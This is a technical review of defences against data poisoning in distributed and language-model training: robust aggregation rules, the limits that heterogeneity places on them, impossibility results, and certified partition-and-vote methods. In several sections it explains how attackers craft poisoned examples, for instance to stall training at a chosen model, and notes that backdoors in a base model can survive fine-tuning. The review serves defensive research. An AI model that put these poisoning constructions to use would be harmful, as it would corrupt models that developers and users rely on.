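In experiments, the rules differ more than the proofs suggest. *Fixing by Mixing* reports a test in which 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Each honest participant had a very different mix of digits. Without attackers, accuracy was 98 percent. Under the most damaging of five attacks, it fell to 10 percent with Krum, no better than guessing, 19 percent with the coordinate-wise median, 27 percent with the trimmed mean and 58 percent with the geometric median. With nearest-neighbour mixing added, the worst results for the same four rules were between 70 and 79 percent. Accuracy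 with the trimmed mean rose from 27 to 79 percent, although its proven κ is worse with mixing than without.

A κ for one step gives a guarantee for the whole training run. If participants compute gradients on all their data, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the squared length of the average honest gradient falls to at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks as training continues. For gradients computed on small random batches, the *Trilemma* paper improves the bound by replacing G² with the largest variance in any one direction, but multiplies it by a constant of 480 instead of 4. With κ = 0.041, the bound is about 20 times that variance, which is too loose to be much use. Constants in such proofs are rarely tight, so the order of the bound is more informative than its value.

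### When honest contributors differ

For some simple problems, the fixed ceiling G² in these guarantees does not exist. *Robust Distributed Learning* gives an example with two honest contributors and one parameter θ. One contributor's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. Their average is θ/2, and each is θ/2 away from it, so the average squared distance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows.

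The paper therefore uses a condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. Write gᵢ for the gradient of honest contributor i and g for the honest average. Then at every setting of the parameters,

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

The condition allows honest contributors to disagree by up to a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the average gradient g. G bounds the disagreement that remains at the best model, where g is zero, and B bounds how fast disagreement grows away from that model. The two contributors in the example satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

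B affects how many attackers training can withstand. An aggregation rule's squared error is at most κ times the honest variance, and so at most κG² + κB²‖g‖². If κB² is 1 or more, the error can be as long as the honest gradient itself, and a step may then make no progress at all. Allouah and colleagues prove that training works if κB² is below 1. With the best possible κ, this condition becomes

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

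They also prove that no algorithm of any kind can do better. The breakdown point is thus 1/(2 + B²), which equals the classical one half only when B is zero. Below the breakdown point, every algorithm must in the worst case leave the honest loss above its minimum by at least

(1/8μ) × f G² / (n − (2 + B²)f).

Here μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss, so a small μ means the loss is nearly flat in some direction.

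The proof compares two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart. In the example of the company that trains a model for heating engineers, 980 of the 1,000 websites hardly mention relief valves, so the parameter that governs advice about them makes almost no difference to how well the model fits their text. The model fits the advice on ten other sites best when this parameter is 0, and the advice on the last ten best when it has some distant value z. In one scenario, the first ten are poisoned, and the best model for the honest sites has the parameter near z. In the other, the last ten are poisoned, and the best value is 0. The data are the same in both scenarios, so the algorithm returns the same model, which must be far from the best one in at least one of them.

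The size of the error depends on how large z can be, which G and B limit. If the 980 indifferent sites have gradients of almost zero and the ten honest specialists all have the same long gradient, the variance among the 990 honest sites is 98 (980/10) times the squared length of their average gradient. When B² is 98 or more, the condition allows such a population however large z is, so the unavoidable error has no limit. The formula comes from this calculation, and for B² = 98 it gives 1/(2 + 98), or exactly 1 percent.

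With 1 percent of contributors poisoned, raising B² from 0 to 3 barely increases the unavoidable excess loss, from 0.00128 × G²/μ to 0.00132 × G²/μ. The breakdown point at B² = 3 is 20 percent. At B² = 90 the excess loss is about twelve times as high as at B² = 3. At B² = 99 the breakdown point is 1/101, or 0.99 percent, so no guarantee is possible with 1 percent poisoned.

Known rules fail at smaller values of B² because none attains the smallest possible κ. With the table's values of κ, the condition κB² < 1 allows B² up to about 24 for smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging, 16 for the trimmed mean, and only 2.4 for the geometric median after mixing.

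All of this allows participants to send arbitrary vectors. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) shows that such vectors can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned datasets can.

### How large is B?

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that the condition always holds with

B² = 2L_max/μ − 1,

where L_max is the largest curvature of any honest contributor's loss. A ratio L_max/μ of 2 gives a B² of 3, and a ratio of 50 gives 99. Mathematicians call a problem badly conditioned when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, and a ratio of 50 is not extreme. At a ratio of 1,000, the formula gives a breakdown point of about 0.05 percent, or one poisoned contributor in 2,000.

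The heating sites show why bad conditioning can be dangerous. The average loss is nearly flat in the direction that affects predictions about relief valves because most sites don't mention them, but the loss on the few sites that do is steep. Those few contributors therefore determine where the minimum lies in that direction, and an equally small number of attackers can compete with them.

However, the formula is an upper estimate, and the true B² may be much smaller. For the two contributors with gradients θ and 0, L_max is 1 and μ is one half, so the formula gives 3, while the true value is 1. If all honest contributors had identical data, B would be zero however badly conditioned the problem was. A large L_max/μ therefore means only that the theorem may fail to give a guarantee, and we have to measure how much the gradients actually disagree. The formula also doesn't apply directly to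 a neural network, whose loss isn't convex. In that case, the squared length of the average honest gradient must be at least a quarter of fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f) in the worst case.

*Robust Distributed Learning* tests the theory on small problems. In one experiment, seven honest and three Byzantine participants trained a linear regression, with each honest participant holding one distinct data point. The Byzantine participants tried four attacks: reversing the sign of their gradients, sending vectors that pointed against the honest average, shifting the average by an amount small enough to pass as honest variation, and copying one honest participant so that its data counted several times. Training with nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean succeeded against these attacks, though more slowly than without attackers. The (G, B) theory covers this problem and also predicts the slower progress.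 A theory with a fixed ceiling G² could not have predicted the result, because no such ceiling exists for this problem.

In a larger regression with 20 honest participants, the upper bound followed the shape of the measured error fairly well. But once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine, the bound was useless because it exceeded the loss of the untrained model.

The third test used handwritten digits, with ten honest participants who each held examples of only one digit. Training failed with all four rules tested, even after mixing, once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to a B² of 2 if the rules were perfect. This is good evidence that heterogeneity lowers the breakdown point in practice, but the test used a linear classifier and at most 19 participants.

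### The cost at language-model scale

Ordinary training adds each gradient to a running total and then discards the gradient. Most aggregation rules compare the gradients, so the server must keep one per contributor. For a model with ten billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each gradient takes up 20 gigabytes. Each step therefore needs 20 terabytes for a thousand contributors, or 20 petabytes for a million.

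Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing also compute the distance between every pair of vectors. A million contributors make 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and each comparison involves ten billion numbers, so the total is at least 5 × 10²¹ operations. An ordinary training step on two million tokens takes about 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The defence would therefore require tens of thousands of times as many operations as the training step itself.

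Sampling a thousand contributors at each step would reduce the comparisons to about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, a few percent of the step's total computation. But fewer vectors weaken the guarantee. If honest gradients are pure noise in all ten billion directions, the possible error at a single step rises from about 10 units with a million contributors to about 320 with a thousand. Some samples will also contain well over 1 percent poisoned contributors by chance.

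Spectral methods also require a lot of computation, a problem that Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) examine in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*. Finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes time of order d³, where d is the number of dimensions. They estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 dimensions, and language models have ten billion or more. Approximate methods take time of order n²d for n vectors, which is practical for a thousand vectors but not for a million.

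Practical versions have therefore split the coordinates into blocks of, say, 1,000 and run the filter on each block separately. Choudhary and his co-authors found that this loses the filter's main advantage. The error within each block stays small, but errors in different blocks add up by the Pythagorean theorem, as they do for the coordinate-wise median, so the bound grows with the square root of the number of blocks, and hence with √d. Ten billion parameters make ten million blocks, which makes the bound about 3,000 times as large as for a single block. In several of their tests on image classifiers trained with the block version, an attack that corrupted 20 percent of the vectors reduced accuracy from over 80 percent to below 10 percent, whereas earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5 points.

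Two of the same researchers helped write a reply, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). Its algorithm avoids blocks by randomly compressing each gradient to a number of values that grows only with the logarithm of d, which approximately preserves the distances between vectors. At the paper's setting, a gradient of ten billion numbers would become about 2,300. The algorithm finds the direction of greatest variance among the compressed vectors, removes outliers along it, and averages the full gradients of the remaining contributors. Its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the input. It doesn't require the variance of the honest gradients as an input, because it stops when the top eigenvalue stops changing. In the paper's experiments, it was over 300 times faster than the standard filter above 8,000 dimensions and countered ten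 attacks, including some on language models. It reduced accuracy by at most 2 percent when there was no attack.

The proof is weaker than the experiments. It requires the corrupted fraction to be below one twelfth, and it limits the error to √20 × (2/ε + 2) times the honest standard deviation in the worst direction. This multiple does not depend on d, but at ε = 1 percent it is about 900, while the standard filter's bound is of order 0.1 standard deviations. The guarantee gets worse as the share of poisoned contributors falls, probably because of the method of proof and not the algorithm. Lee and his co-authors also exclude attacks that reach their goal without moving the average much at any step.

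Published uses in language-model training are recent and small. According to *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of several language models, work on Byzantine-robust training targets tens to thousands of participants. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tests a new aggregation method on Qwen-2.5, with about 0.5 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2, with about 1.2 billion. The participants train the models to sort texts by topic, using one dataset of 120,000 news articles in four categories and another of 1.4 million examples in ten. Both models had already been pretrained, Qwen on 18 trillion tokens and Llama on up to 9 trillion, so the method protects only the training after that.

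## The case against: impossibility results for large models trained on varied data

Every guarantee so far gets weaker as honest contributors differ more from one another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the text used to train large models varies too much for any aggregation rule to give a useful guarantee. They accept that a developer could secure a model trained on uniform data. But they claim that accuracy conflicts with security in large models, because the things that make a large model accurate also let a few contributors distort it. They also claim that accuracy conflicts with privacy.

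### The premises

An accurate model needs more text than anyone can check. The paper estimates that English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, all the world's books have about 10¹³, and a billion people each typing 300 words a day would produce about 10¹⁵ in ten years. Books can also be unsafe, since many contain propaganda or outdated medical advice.

An accurate model also needs many parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that models do best when they are large enough to memorise their training data. This is doubtful for language models. A model with ten billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, while the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining text take up about 24 terabytes, at roughly four characters per token, so the model could memorise only a small part of the text. But the rest of the argument requires only that the model have many parameters, which language models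 do.

People also write very differently. One can often guess who wrote a message from its style alone, which would be impossible if everyone's text came from the same distribution.

Finally, most people supply very little text, so their gradients also differ by chance. If the gradients of single data points have variance σ² in each of d directions, the average over m data points typically lies σ√(d/m) from its value with unlimited data. For ten billion parameters and 1,000 data points, that distance is about 3,000σ. Gradients on language data are also heavy-tailed, meaning a few are much longer than the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say this is because most ways of finishing a sentence are rare.

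The argument depends mainly on the differences between people and the shortage of data per person. According to the paper, training could withstand any poisoned minority if all contributors drew plenty of data from one distribution.

### From averages to training

Training is at least as hard to protect from poisoning as an average. Suppose the loss of contributor n is ‖θ − xₙ‖², the squared distance between the parameters θ and some vector xₙ. The parameters that minimise the total loss are then the mean of the xₙ. A training algorithm that resists poisoning on every problem must resist it on this one, so it must also be a robust mean estimator. Any limit on the accuracy of robust mean estimators therefore applies to such an algorithm too.

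This is correct, but it concerns algorithms that must work on every problem. A language-model developer has one kind of problem, and its loss is very different from ‖θ − xₙ‖². El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that each training step averages gradients, so a limit on how accurately an average can be estimated applies at every step. That is a better reason to expect trouble, although a limit on the error of one step does not by itself determine how far the finished model will be from the right one.

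### Two situations that look the same

The paper's limit on averages is its Theorem 2. There are N contributors, f of them poisoned, and each sends a vector no longer than Δ. The theorem states that no estimator can guarantee a squared error of at most

f²Δ² / 2(N − f)².

In the proof, N − f contributors send the vector at −Δ on a line through the origin, and the other f send the vector at +Δ.

Perhaps the f contributors at +Δ are the poisoned ones. The honest average is then −Δ.

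But perhaps f of the contributors at −Δ are poisoned, and everyone at +Δ is honest. The honest group then consists of N − 2f vectors at −Δ and f at +Δ, and its average is

−Δ + 2fΔ/(N − f).

The estimator receives the same N vectors in both situations, so it returns the same answer. The two honest averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, and no point can be closer than half that distance to both. The error is therefore at least fΔ/(N − f) in at least one of the situations, and the squared error is at least f²Δ²/(N − f)². This bound on the squared error is twice the value in the theorem.

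For a sense of scale, El-Mhamdi and colleagues take a model with d = 10¹² parameters and assume that Δ is about √d, or a million. They suppose that one contributor in a thousand is poisoned, which they call extremely optimistic given the number of fake accounts. Then f²/(N − f)² is about 10⁻⁶, and the squared error is at least about 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 10⁶. (With the theorem's extra factor of one half it would be 5 × 10⁵.)

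A squared error of 10⁶ is a distance of 1,000, which is a thousandth of the length of an honest vector. Whether this is a lot depends on the length of the average honest gradient, because honest vectors that point in different directions mostly cancel. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide numbers for a rough answer in *OpenGNS*. They trained language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and recorded the total variance of the gradients and the squared length of the average gradient. In well-tuned runs, the ratio of variance to squared length ended between 500,000 and a million tokens, so the noise is as small as the average gradient only after averaging over that many tokens.

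For a document of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of a million tokens makes the total variance about 1,000 times the squared length of the average gradient, so a typical document's gradient is about 32 times as long as the average gradient. If documents are the units and one in a thousand is poisoned, the unavoidable error in Theorem 2 is about 3 percent of the average gradient, and with 1 percent poisoned it is about a third. These errors are serious, but much less alarming than the figure of 10⁶ suggests. They matter more as training goes on, because the average honest gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best fit, while documents continue to differ from one another. An error that was small at first can eventually be as large as the gradient.

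### Does the spread lie in one direction?

The figure of 10⁶ combines two conflicting assumptions. It uses a length of √d, which one would expect if the vectors varied equally in all d directions with variance 1 in each, but the proof puts every vector on a single line. The following comparison is this report's own calculation.

If the honest vectors varied equally in all directions, the top eigenvalue of their covariance would be 1. With enough data, a robust estimator's error would then be of order √ε. For one poisoned contributor in a thousand, the error would be around 0.03 instead of 1,000.

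Theorem 2 is consistent with that bound. When the contributors at +Δ are honest, the variance of the honest vectors along the line is about 4εΔ², or 4 × 10⁹. The bound σ√ε is then about 63,000 × 0.032, or 2,000, which is the same order as the theorem's 1,000. So the two sides agree on how the error depends on the top eigenvalue, but disagree on how large that eigenvalue is for real contributors.

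El-Mhamdi and colleagues would still have a strong case if the variation were equal in all directions. Having fewer contributors than parameters by itself raises the top eigenvalue to at least d/N, as in the earlier example with ten billion parameters. The table applies this bound to vectors of length 10⁶ in 10¹² dimensions, with 0.1 percent of contributors poisoned.

| How honest vectors vary | Top eigenvalue | Order of error |
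|---|---|---|
| Equally in all directions, unlimited contributors | 1 | 0.03 |
| Equally in all directions, a billion contributors | about 1,000 | 1 |
| Equally in all directions, a million contributors | about 10⁶ | 32 |
| Along one line, as in Theorem 2 | 4 × 10⁹ | 1,000–2,000 |

Real gradients presumably fall somewhere in between. The effective dimension, which is the total variance divided by the top eigenvalue, measures where they fall. If honest vectors have a typical length of Δ and an effective dimension of r, the top eigenvalue is about Δ²/r, and a good spectral method has an error of order Δ√(ε/r). Throwing away every vector longer than Δ and averaging the rest is much cruder, but its error is at most 2εΔ. The spectral method is better only if r is larger than about 1/ε, which is about 1,000 for one poisoned contributor in a thousand and about 100 for one in a hundred. Below these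 values, no method can improve much on Theorem 2's figure without further assumptions about the honest data.

Researchers could settle the question by computing a gradient for each of several thousand honest contributors at the same model parameters, subtracting the average gradient from each, and comparing the effective dimension of the centered gradients with 1/ε.

### What the measurements show

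Nobody seems to have published this measurement for a language model, but several papers come close. Aach and colleagues measured the total variance but not the top eigenvalue, so their data don't show how the variance is distributed.

In *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of a small model, DistilRoBERTa, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They collected the average gradient at each of 2,000 training steps and computed the singular values of the resulting table, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances along its main directions. The k-th largest singular value fell roughly as k⁻⁰·⁶. If this fit held for the top 1,000 directions, the effective dimension would be only about 4. When they repeated the training using only the top 100 directions of the gradient,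 the model did as well as before.

This is weaker support for El-Mhamdi and colleagues than it looks, because the gradients were averages over many examples. Averaging shrinks the differences between examples and keeps what they share, so these gradients look more alike than those of separate contributors would. Li and colleagues also did not subtract the overall average before the analysis.

In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) came closer by computing a separate gradient for each of 512 text sequences, mostly in 12-layer language models. They did this for one weight matrix at a time, usually in the last layer, again without subtracting the average. The degree of concentration depended on the matrix. Since 512 vectors cannot have an effective dimension above 512, a test of this size could not show that a filter would help against one poisoned contributor in a thousand, where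 the threshold is 1,000, though it could for one in a hundred.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the 64 strongest directions of the gradient covariance held 86 to 91 percent of the variance. If 64 directions hold 86 percent, the strongest one holds at least 1.3 percent, so the effective dimension is at most about 75. These are probably gradients with respect to the model's internal activations, though, not its parameters. The estimates used only 200 text samples for each of these models, and the paper warns that the directions were not stable with so few.

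Some evidence also suggests that gradients may share directions because the examples call for the same kind of answer. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats each, such as yes or no, a choice of four letters, or structured text, and compared the gradients in models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. After a correction for the noise in single examples, gradients from different benchmarks with the same kind of answer had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was about 0 when the questions were the same but the kinds of answer differed.

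Honest contributors who use the same format probably push the model in a common direction. Even a weak common direction can matter. Suppose a third of honest gradients share a direction that accounts for 1 percent of their squared length, and the rest have no component along it. The variance in this direction is ⅓ × ⅔ × 1 percent, or about 0.22 percent of the total, so the effective dimension is at most 450. That is too low for a filter to help against one poisoned contributor in a thousand, although it may be enough against one in a hundred.

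On balance, these results suggest that gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, which favours El-Mhamdi and colleagues. But none of the results comes from text grouped by contributor, and each has at least one feature that could exaggerate this difference or make it uncertain.

Measuring the effective dimension, the decisive quantity, looks feasible. It can be computed from the inner products between gradients, which random compression roughly preserves. Kim and colleagues, for example, compressed each gradient to 16,384 numbers. A developer who recorded which website or account supplied each document could compress one gradient for each of 10,000 contributors and analyse the 10,000 by 10,000 table of inner products.

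### Holding a model in place

Theorem 2 limits the accuracy of an average, while *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves a result about the model an attacker can produce. The result covers linear and logistic regression, in which a model with D parameters α predicts a label from a list of D features x using the weighted sum α·x. The training set has H honest examples and P poisoned ones, and the attacker chooses both the features and the labels of the poisoned examples.

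With no defence, one poisoned example is enough to make training stop at a model the attacker chooses. In linear regression, an example with features x and label y has the gradient (α·x − y)x at a model α. The attacker can make this gradient equal any vector g by submitting the features x = g and the label y = α·g − 1. To make training stop at α, they set g to minus the sum of the honest gradients there, so that the total gradient is zero.

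Robust aggregation rules prevent a single example from having this much influence. But Hoang proves that clipping and the geometric median still fail if the model is large enough, namely if

D ≥ 169 H²/P².

The theorem also requires that honest feature vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, that D is at least 1,024, and that H is at least 6,272 × D × ln D. Then, for any target model α, the probability is at least 1 − 2/D that some set of P poisoned examples makes α a resting point, where the aggregated gradient is exactly zero.

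Every example pulls on the geometric median with equal force. In linear regression, that pull is along the example's features. When the number of dimensions D is large, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so only about 1/√D of an honest example's pull is towards a better model. The rest points in a random direction and cancels against the pulls of other examples. Hoang shows that H honest examples together pull with a force of at most about 13H/√D.

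The attacker submits P examples with random features x, drawn just like the honest ones, and labels y = α·x, which the target model fits perfectly. The gradients of these examples are therefore all zero at the target model, and the median stays at zero unless the honest examples pull on it with a force greater than P. They cannot do so if P is at least 13H/√D, and squaring both sides of this inequality gives the condition in the theorem. Because the attacker's features are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones, inspecting the features alone would not reveal the attack.

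If 1 percent of the data are poisoned, H/P is about 100 and the threshold is 169 × 100², or 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters are highly insecure if trained on web data. At ten billion parameters, 13/√D is 0.00013, so about one poisoned example in 7,700 would be enough.

These figures are less practical than they look because the condition on H requires at least 150 billion honest examples for a model with 1.7 million parameters. Hoang notes that the attack still works with fewer honest examples if P is at least 728√(H ln D). For 6 billion documents and ten billion parameters, this threshold is about 270 million poisoned documents, or 4.5 percent. The constants come from a proof and may be much larger than necessary.

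### Smaller models as a defence

If extra parameters help the attacker, a developer could use fewer. Hoang tested this on artificial data with 5,000 honest examples. He ordered the features from most to least informative and trained models on only the first d, out of up to 5,000 for linear regression and up to 1,000 for logistic regression. The poisoned examples produced very large gradients that pushed the model directly away from the correct one.

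As d increased, the error first fell, because the model had more information, and then rose, eventually above that of an untrained model. The best value of d was lower with more poisoned examples. With the trimmed mean, two poisoned examples among 5,002 were enough to greatly harm the linear regression. Hoang also varied the number of random features that a linear classifier could use on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and found the same U-shaped curve with at most 1 percent poison.

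These experiments support the idea that an attacker gains from extra dimensions, but provide less evidence that every defence fails. Hoang used the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, whose errors are known to grow with √d, and did not test a spectral filter. The linear regression with 5,000 features also had only one honest example per parameter, far fewer than his theorem assumes.

Developers can reduce the number of dimensions without shrinking the model. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) proposes Horus, a defence for distributed training in which participants train and share only small add-on matrices at two layers. This gives an attacker far fewer parameters to influence, but it protects only the training of those matrices, not the earlier pretraining.

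### Would a spectral filter escape?

Hoang asks whether his result extends to all robust aggregation rules and leaves the question open. For linear regression under the conditions of his theorem, the answer appears to be no. The argument below is this report's own calculation.

Suppose the honest features follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the honest labels are y = β·x, where β is the correct model. At a wrong model α, write w = α − β. An honest example's gradient is (w·x)x, and a short calculation gives

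- an average of w;
- a variance of 2‖w‖² in the direction of w, and ‖w‖² in every other direction.

The total variance is (D + 1)‖w‖², so a single gradient is typically about √D times as long as the average. Clipping and the geometric median therefore fail, because they give every long gradient the same limited influence and lose most of the information about w. But the top eigenvalue of the covariance is only 2‖w‖², whatever the number of parameters. The error of a spectral filter is therefore of order √ε × ‖w‖, which is about a tenth of the length of the average gradient when 1 percent of the examples are poisoned. The aggregated gradient cannot be zero if its error is smaller than the average gradient, so α is not a resting point.

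The constants matter here, and they are known for smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging. With 1 percent poisoned, its κ is 0.041, so its error is at most √(0.041 × 2) ≈ 0.29 times ‖w‖. The rule is far too slow to use, but its bound shows that the attack doesn't work against every rule. Even the plain average would withstand this version of the attack, because 1 percent of zero gradients shortens the average by only 1 percent, although a different attack would defeat it with a single example.

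Hoang's theorem assumes enough data for a filter to work. For D = 1.7 million and ε = 1 percent, a filter needs on the order of D/ε = 170 million examples, and the theorem assumes at least 150 billion. With fewer examples than parameters, the top eigenvalue of the honest gradients grows to about (D/H)‖w‖², and the filter's error reaches the length of the average gradient when D is around H²/P. For a million contributors with one example each, 1 percent of them poisoned, this threshold is about 100 million parameters, which is much higher than Hoang's 1.7 million but far below the size of a large language model. At ten billion parameters, the possible error would be about ten times the average gradient. If the units were instead 6 billion documents, it would be about a quarter of the average gradient, and the guarantee would hold.

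### What changes in a neural network

A defender of Hoang's theorem could reply that noiseless linear regression is an unusually easy case. The correct model fits every honest example exactly, so the honest gradients all shrink to zero as training approaches it, and the filter's error shrinks too. With text, even the best possible language model cannot predict every next word, so honest gradients still vary even when their average is zero. This variation gives the filter's error a floor of order σ√ε, and an attacker may be able to stop training at any model where the average honest gradient is smaller than that.

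Measurements by Aach and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the error floor. Near the end of their runs, the total variance of the gradient for a 1,000-token document was up to about 1,000 times the squared length of the average gradient. With 1 percent of documents poisoned and an effective dimension of r, a filter's error would be about √(10/r) times the length of the average gradient. If r were 4, as the fit by Li and colleagues suggests, the error would be about 1.6 times that length, and an attacker could stop training at that point. If r were 75, it would be about 0.4 times that length, and training could continue for a while. The outcome therefore depends on the effective dimension of real contributors' gradients, as it did for Theorem 2.

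Hoang argues informally that his own threshold also applies to neural networks. The gradient of one classification example can take only as many values as there are possible answers, so it lies in a small part of the parameter space. By the same reasoning as before, an attacker should be able to fix the model in place once D is around H²/P² times the number of answers. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, with 1 percent of the data poisoned, the threshold would be about a billion parameters.

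Hoang does not claim to have proved this. An attacker can produce any gradient in a linear model by choosing the right example, but may not be able to in a neural network. For neural networks, Theorem 2 also assumes an attacker with more freedom than a writer of text may have. Neural network gradients do not point equally in all directions, and Hoang expects that this would raise the threshold. He still advises against giving models in highly adversarial settings, including language processing, more than billions of parameters, even as the amount of training data grows.

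The other difficulty is finding a filter that is both fast and provably good enough. The bound proven for Lee and colleagues' fast algorithm is too loose to rule out Hoang's attack, even in the linear regression above. The standard filter needs far more vectors than a developer who counts contributors is likely to have.

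## A third position: limit what any contributor can change in the output

Both sides so far have focused on how accurately a developer can estimate an average. Other researchers instead ask how many contributors an attacker would need to change the model's answer to a given prompt. This looks like an easier problem because a prompt often has only a few plausible answers, whereas a gradient has billions of coordinates.

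### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a simple method of this kind. The developer divides the training set into S separate parts, or shards, and trains one model on each. At run time, every model answers the prompt, and the developer returns the answer with the most votes.

An added or deleted example changes only one shard, so it changes at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leading answer is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes, k such changes cannot overturn its lead.

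Suppose the heating company divides its 1,000 websites among 100 shards, keeping each site's text in a single shard. When asked about a dripping relief valve, 76 of the 100 models answer "replace it" and 24 answer "tighten it". The gap is 52, so the certificate covers changes to up to 25 sites, and the attacker's ten sites cannot have decided the answer. If the vote had been 55 to 45, the certificate would have covered only four sites.

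The proof doesn't require the honest data to have limited variance or a minimum number of examples per parameter, because it already assumes that one changed example lets the attacker control a model's vote. The developer doesn't need a clean dataset either. If the attacker added k poisoned examples, deleting them would give the clean dataset, so a certificate against k changes implies that training on the clean data would have produced the same answer.

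The certificate holds only if the rule that assigns an example to a shard depends on that example alone. This excludes balancing the shards by size or removing duplicates across the whole corpus, since one planted page could then alter several shards. Training must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed. The certificate guarantees only that a limited number of planted pages can't change the answer, so if most honest sites are wrong about relief valves, it protects the wrong answer.

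### Heterogeneity narrows the vote

Honest contributors who differ a lot still weaken this defense, because models trained on different shards then disagree. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of their test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images on a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, although the two training sets are similar in size. Photographs of cats vary much more than handwritten sevens, so a model needs many more examples to learn what they have in common.

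Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if the best learning method needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, no defence that uses N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. Above that number, a typical sample of n examples contains at least one poisoned example. They prove this limit for several simple problems, including one where the answers to different questions are unrelated, so a model can only memorise them. In that case, the model can tolerate about as many poisoned examples as the average number of times each question appears in the data. For text, this suggests that an attacker who wants to change an isolated fact needs about as many documents as honest people have written about it.

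If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on partition and vote by more than a constant factor, provided the voting models learn as efficiently as possible. Better learning methods would then give better certificates. Wang and colleagues doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on a set of traffic signs just by adding altered copies of the training images.

Suppose only 20 of the honest heating sites discuss relief valves, each in a different shard. At most 20 of the 100 models then have relevant honest text, and the rest guess. If the guesses split evenly between two answers, the vote is 60 to 40 and the certificate covers nine sites, one fewer than the attacker controls. The developer can see this narrow margin in the vote, whereas the heterogeneity constants G and B in the earlier theorems are unknown, and a developer who underestimates them gets a false guarantee.

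### From one label to a whole reply

Levine and Feizi's method chooses among a few labels, but a language model writes a reply token by token, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, by Ghitu and Wicker, deals with this by having all the models vote on one token at a time and adding each winner to the text before the next vote. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

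They call a reply stable against k changes if no such changes can alter any of its tokens, and valid if no such changes can make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Changing "Replace the valve" to "You should replace the valve" violates stability but does no harm. An engineer cares more about whether an attacker could have made the model write "Cap the valve".

Validity is often much easier to certify. Suppose 9 of 20 models vote for "replace", 8 for "renew" and 3 for "cap". Changing one vote can put "renew" ahead, so stability cannot be certified. But to make "cap" win, the attacker must take votes from both leading answers. Four changes produce at best a tie, with 7, 6 and 7 votes, and an outright win takes five. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates the number of changes needed by lowering the leading answers' vote counts together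 until the harmful answer catches up.

The printed formula for the validity certificate appears to contain a mistake. It gives the harmful answer's total votes at a tie, instead of the number of votes it needs to gain to get there. When 17 models vote for the safe answer and 3 for the harmful one, the formula gives 10, although changing 7 votes produces a tie and changing 8 makes the harmful answer win. The two numbers agree when the harmful answer starts with no votes. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their certificates are too large wherever some models already favoured the harmful answer.

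### Tests on tool calls and preference data

The larger experiment tested agents that call external tools, for instance to make a payment. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of such calls, covering 150 tools, into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on each shard. They counted every valid call other than the chosen one as harmful. The median certificate was 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data. This is the maximum possible with 500 shards, since 250 changes can turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. The models together chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning.

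The 249 changes are additions or deletions. Replacing an example counts as two changes because the old and new versions may be in different shards, so the certificate covers only 124 replacements.

Answering took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3, because the GPU ran 500 models in turn. Running them in parallel on enough GPUs would remove the delay without reducing the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but it reduced accuracy to 54 percent and the median certificate to 163.

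The 500 models, each trained on only 100 examples, probably agree so closely largely because they all start from the same base model. If fine-tuning had no effect, the models would be identical, every vote would be unanimous, and every certificate would be 249, but accuracy would be 40 percent. A large certificate is therefore impressive only together with the gain in accuracy. The shared base is also the method's main weakness. A backdoor in the base model could survive in all 500 copies and win the vote, so the guarantee covers only the data added afterwards and assumes that the base is clean.

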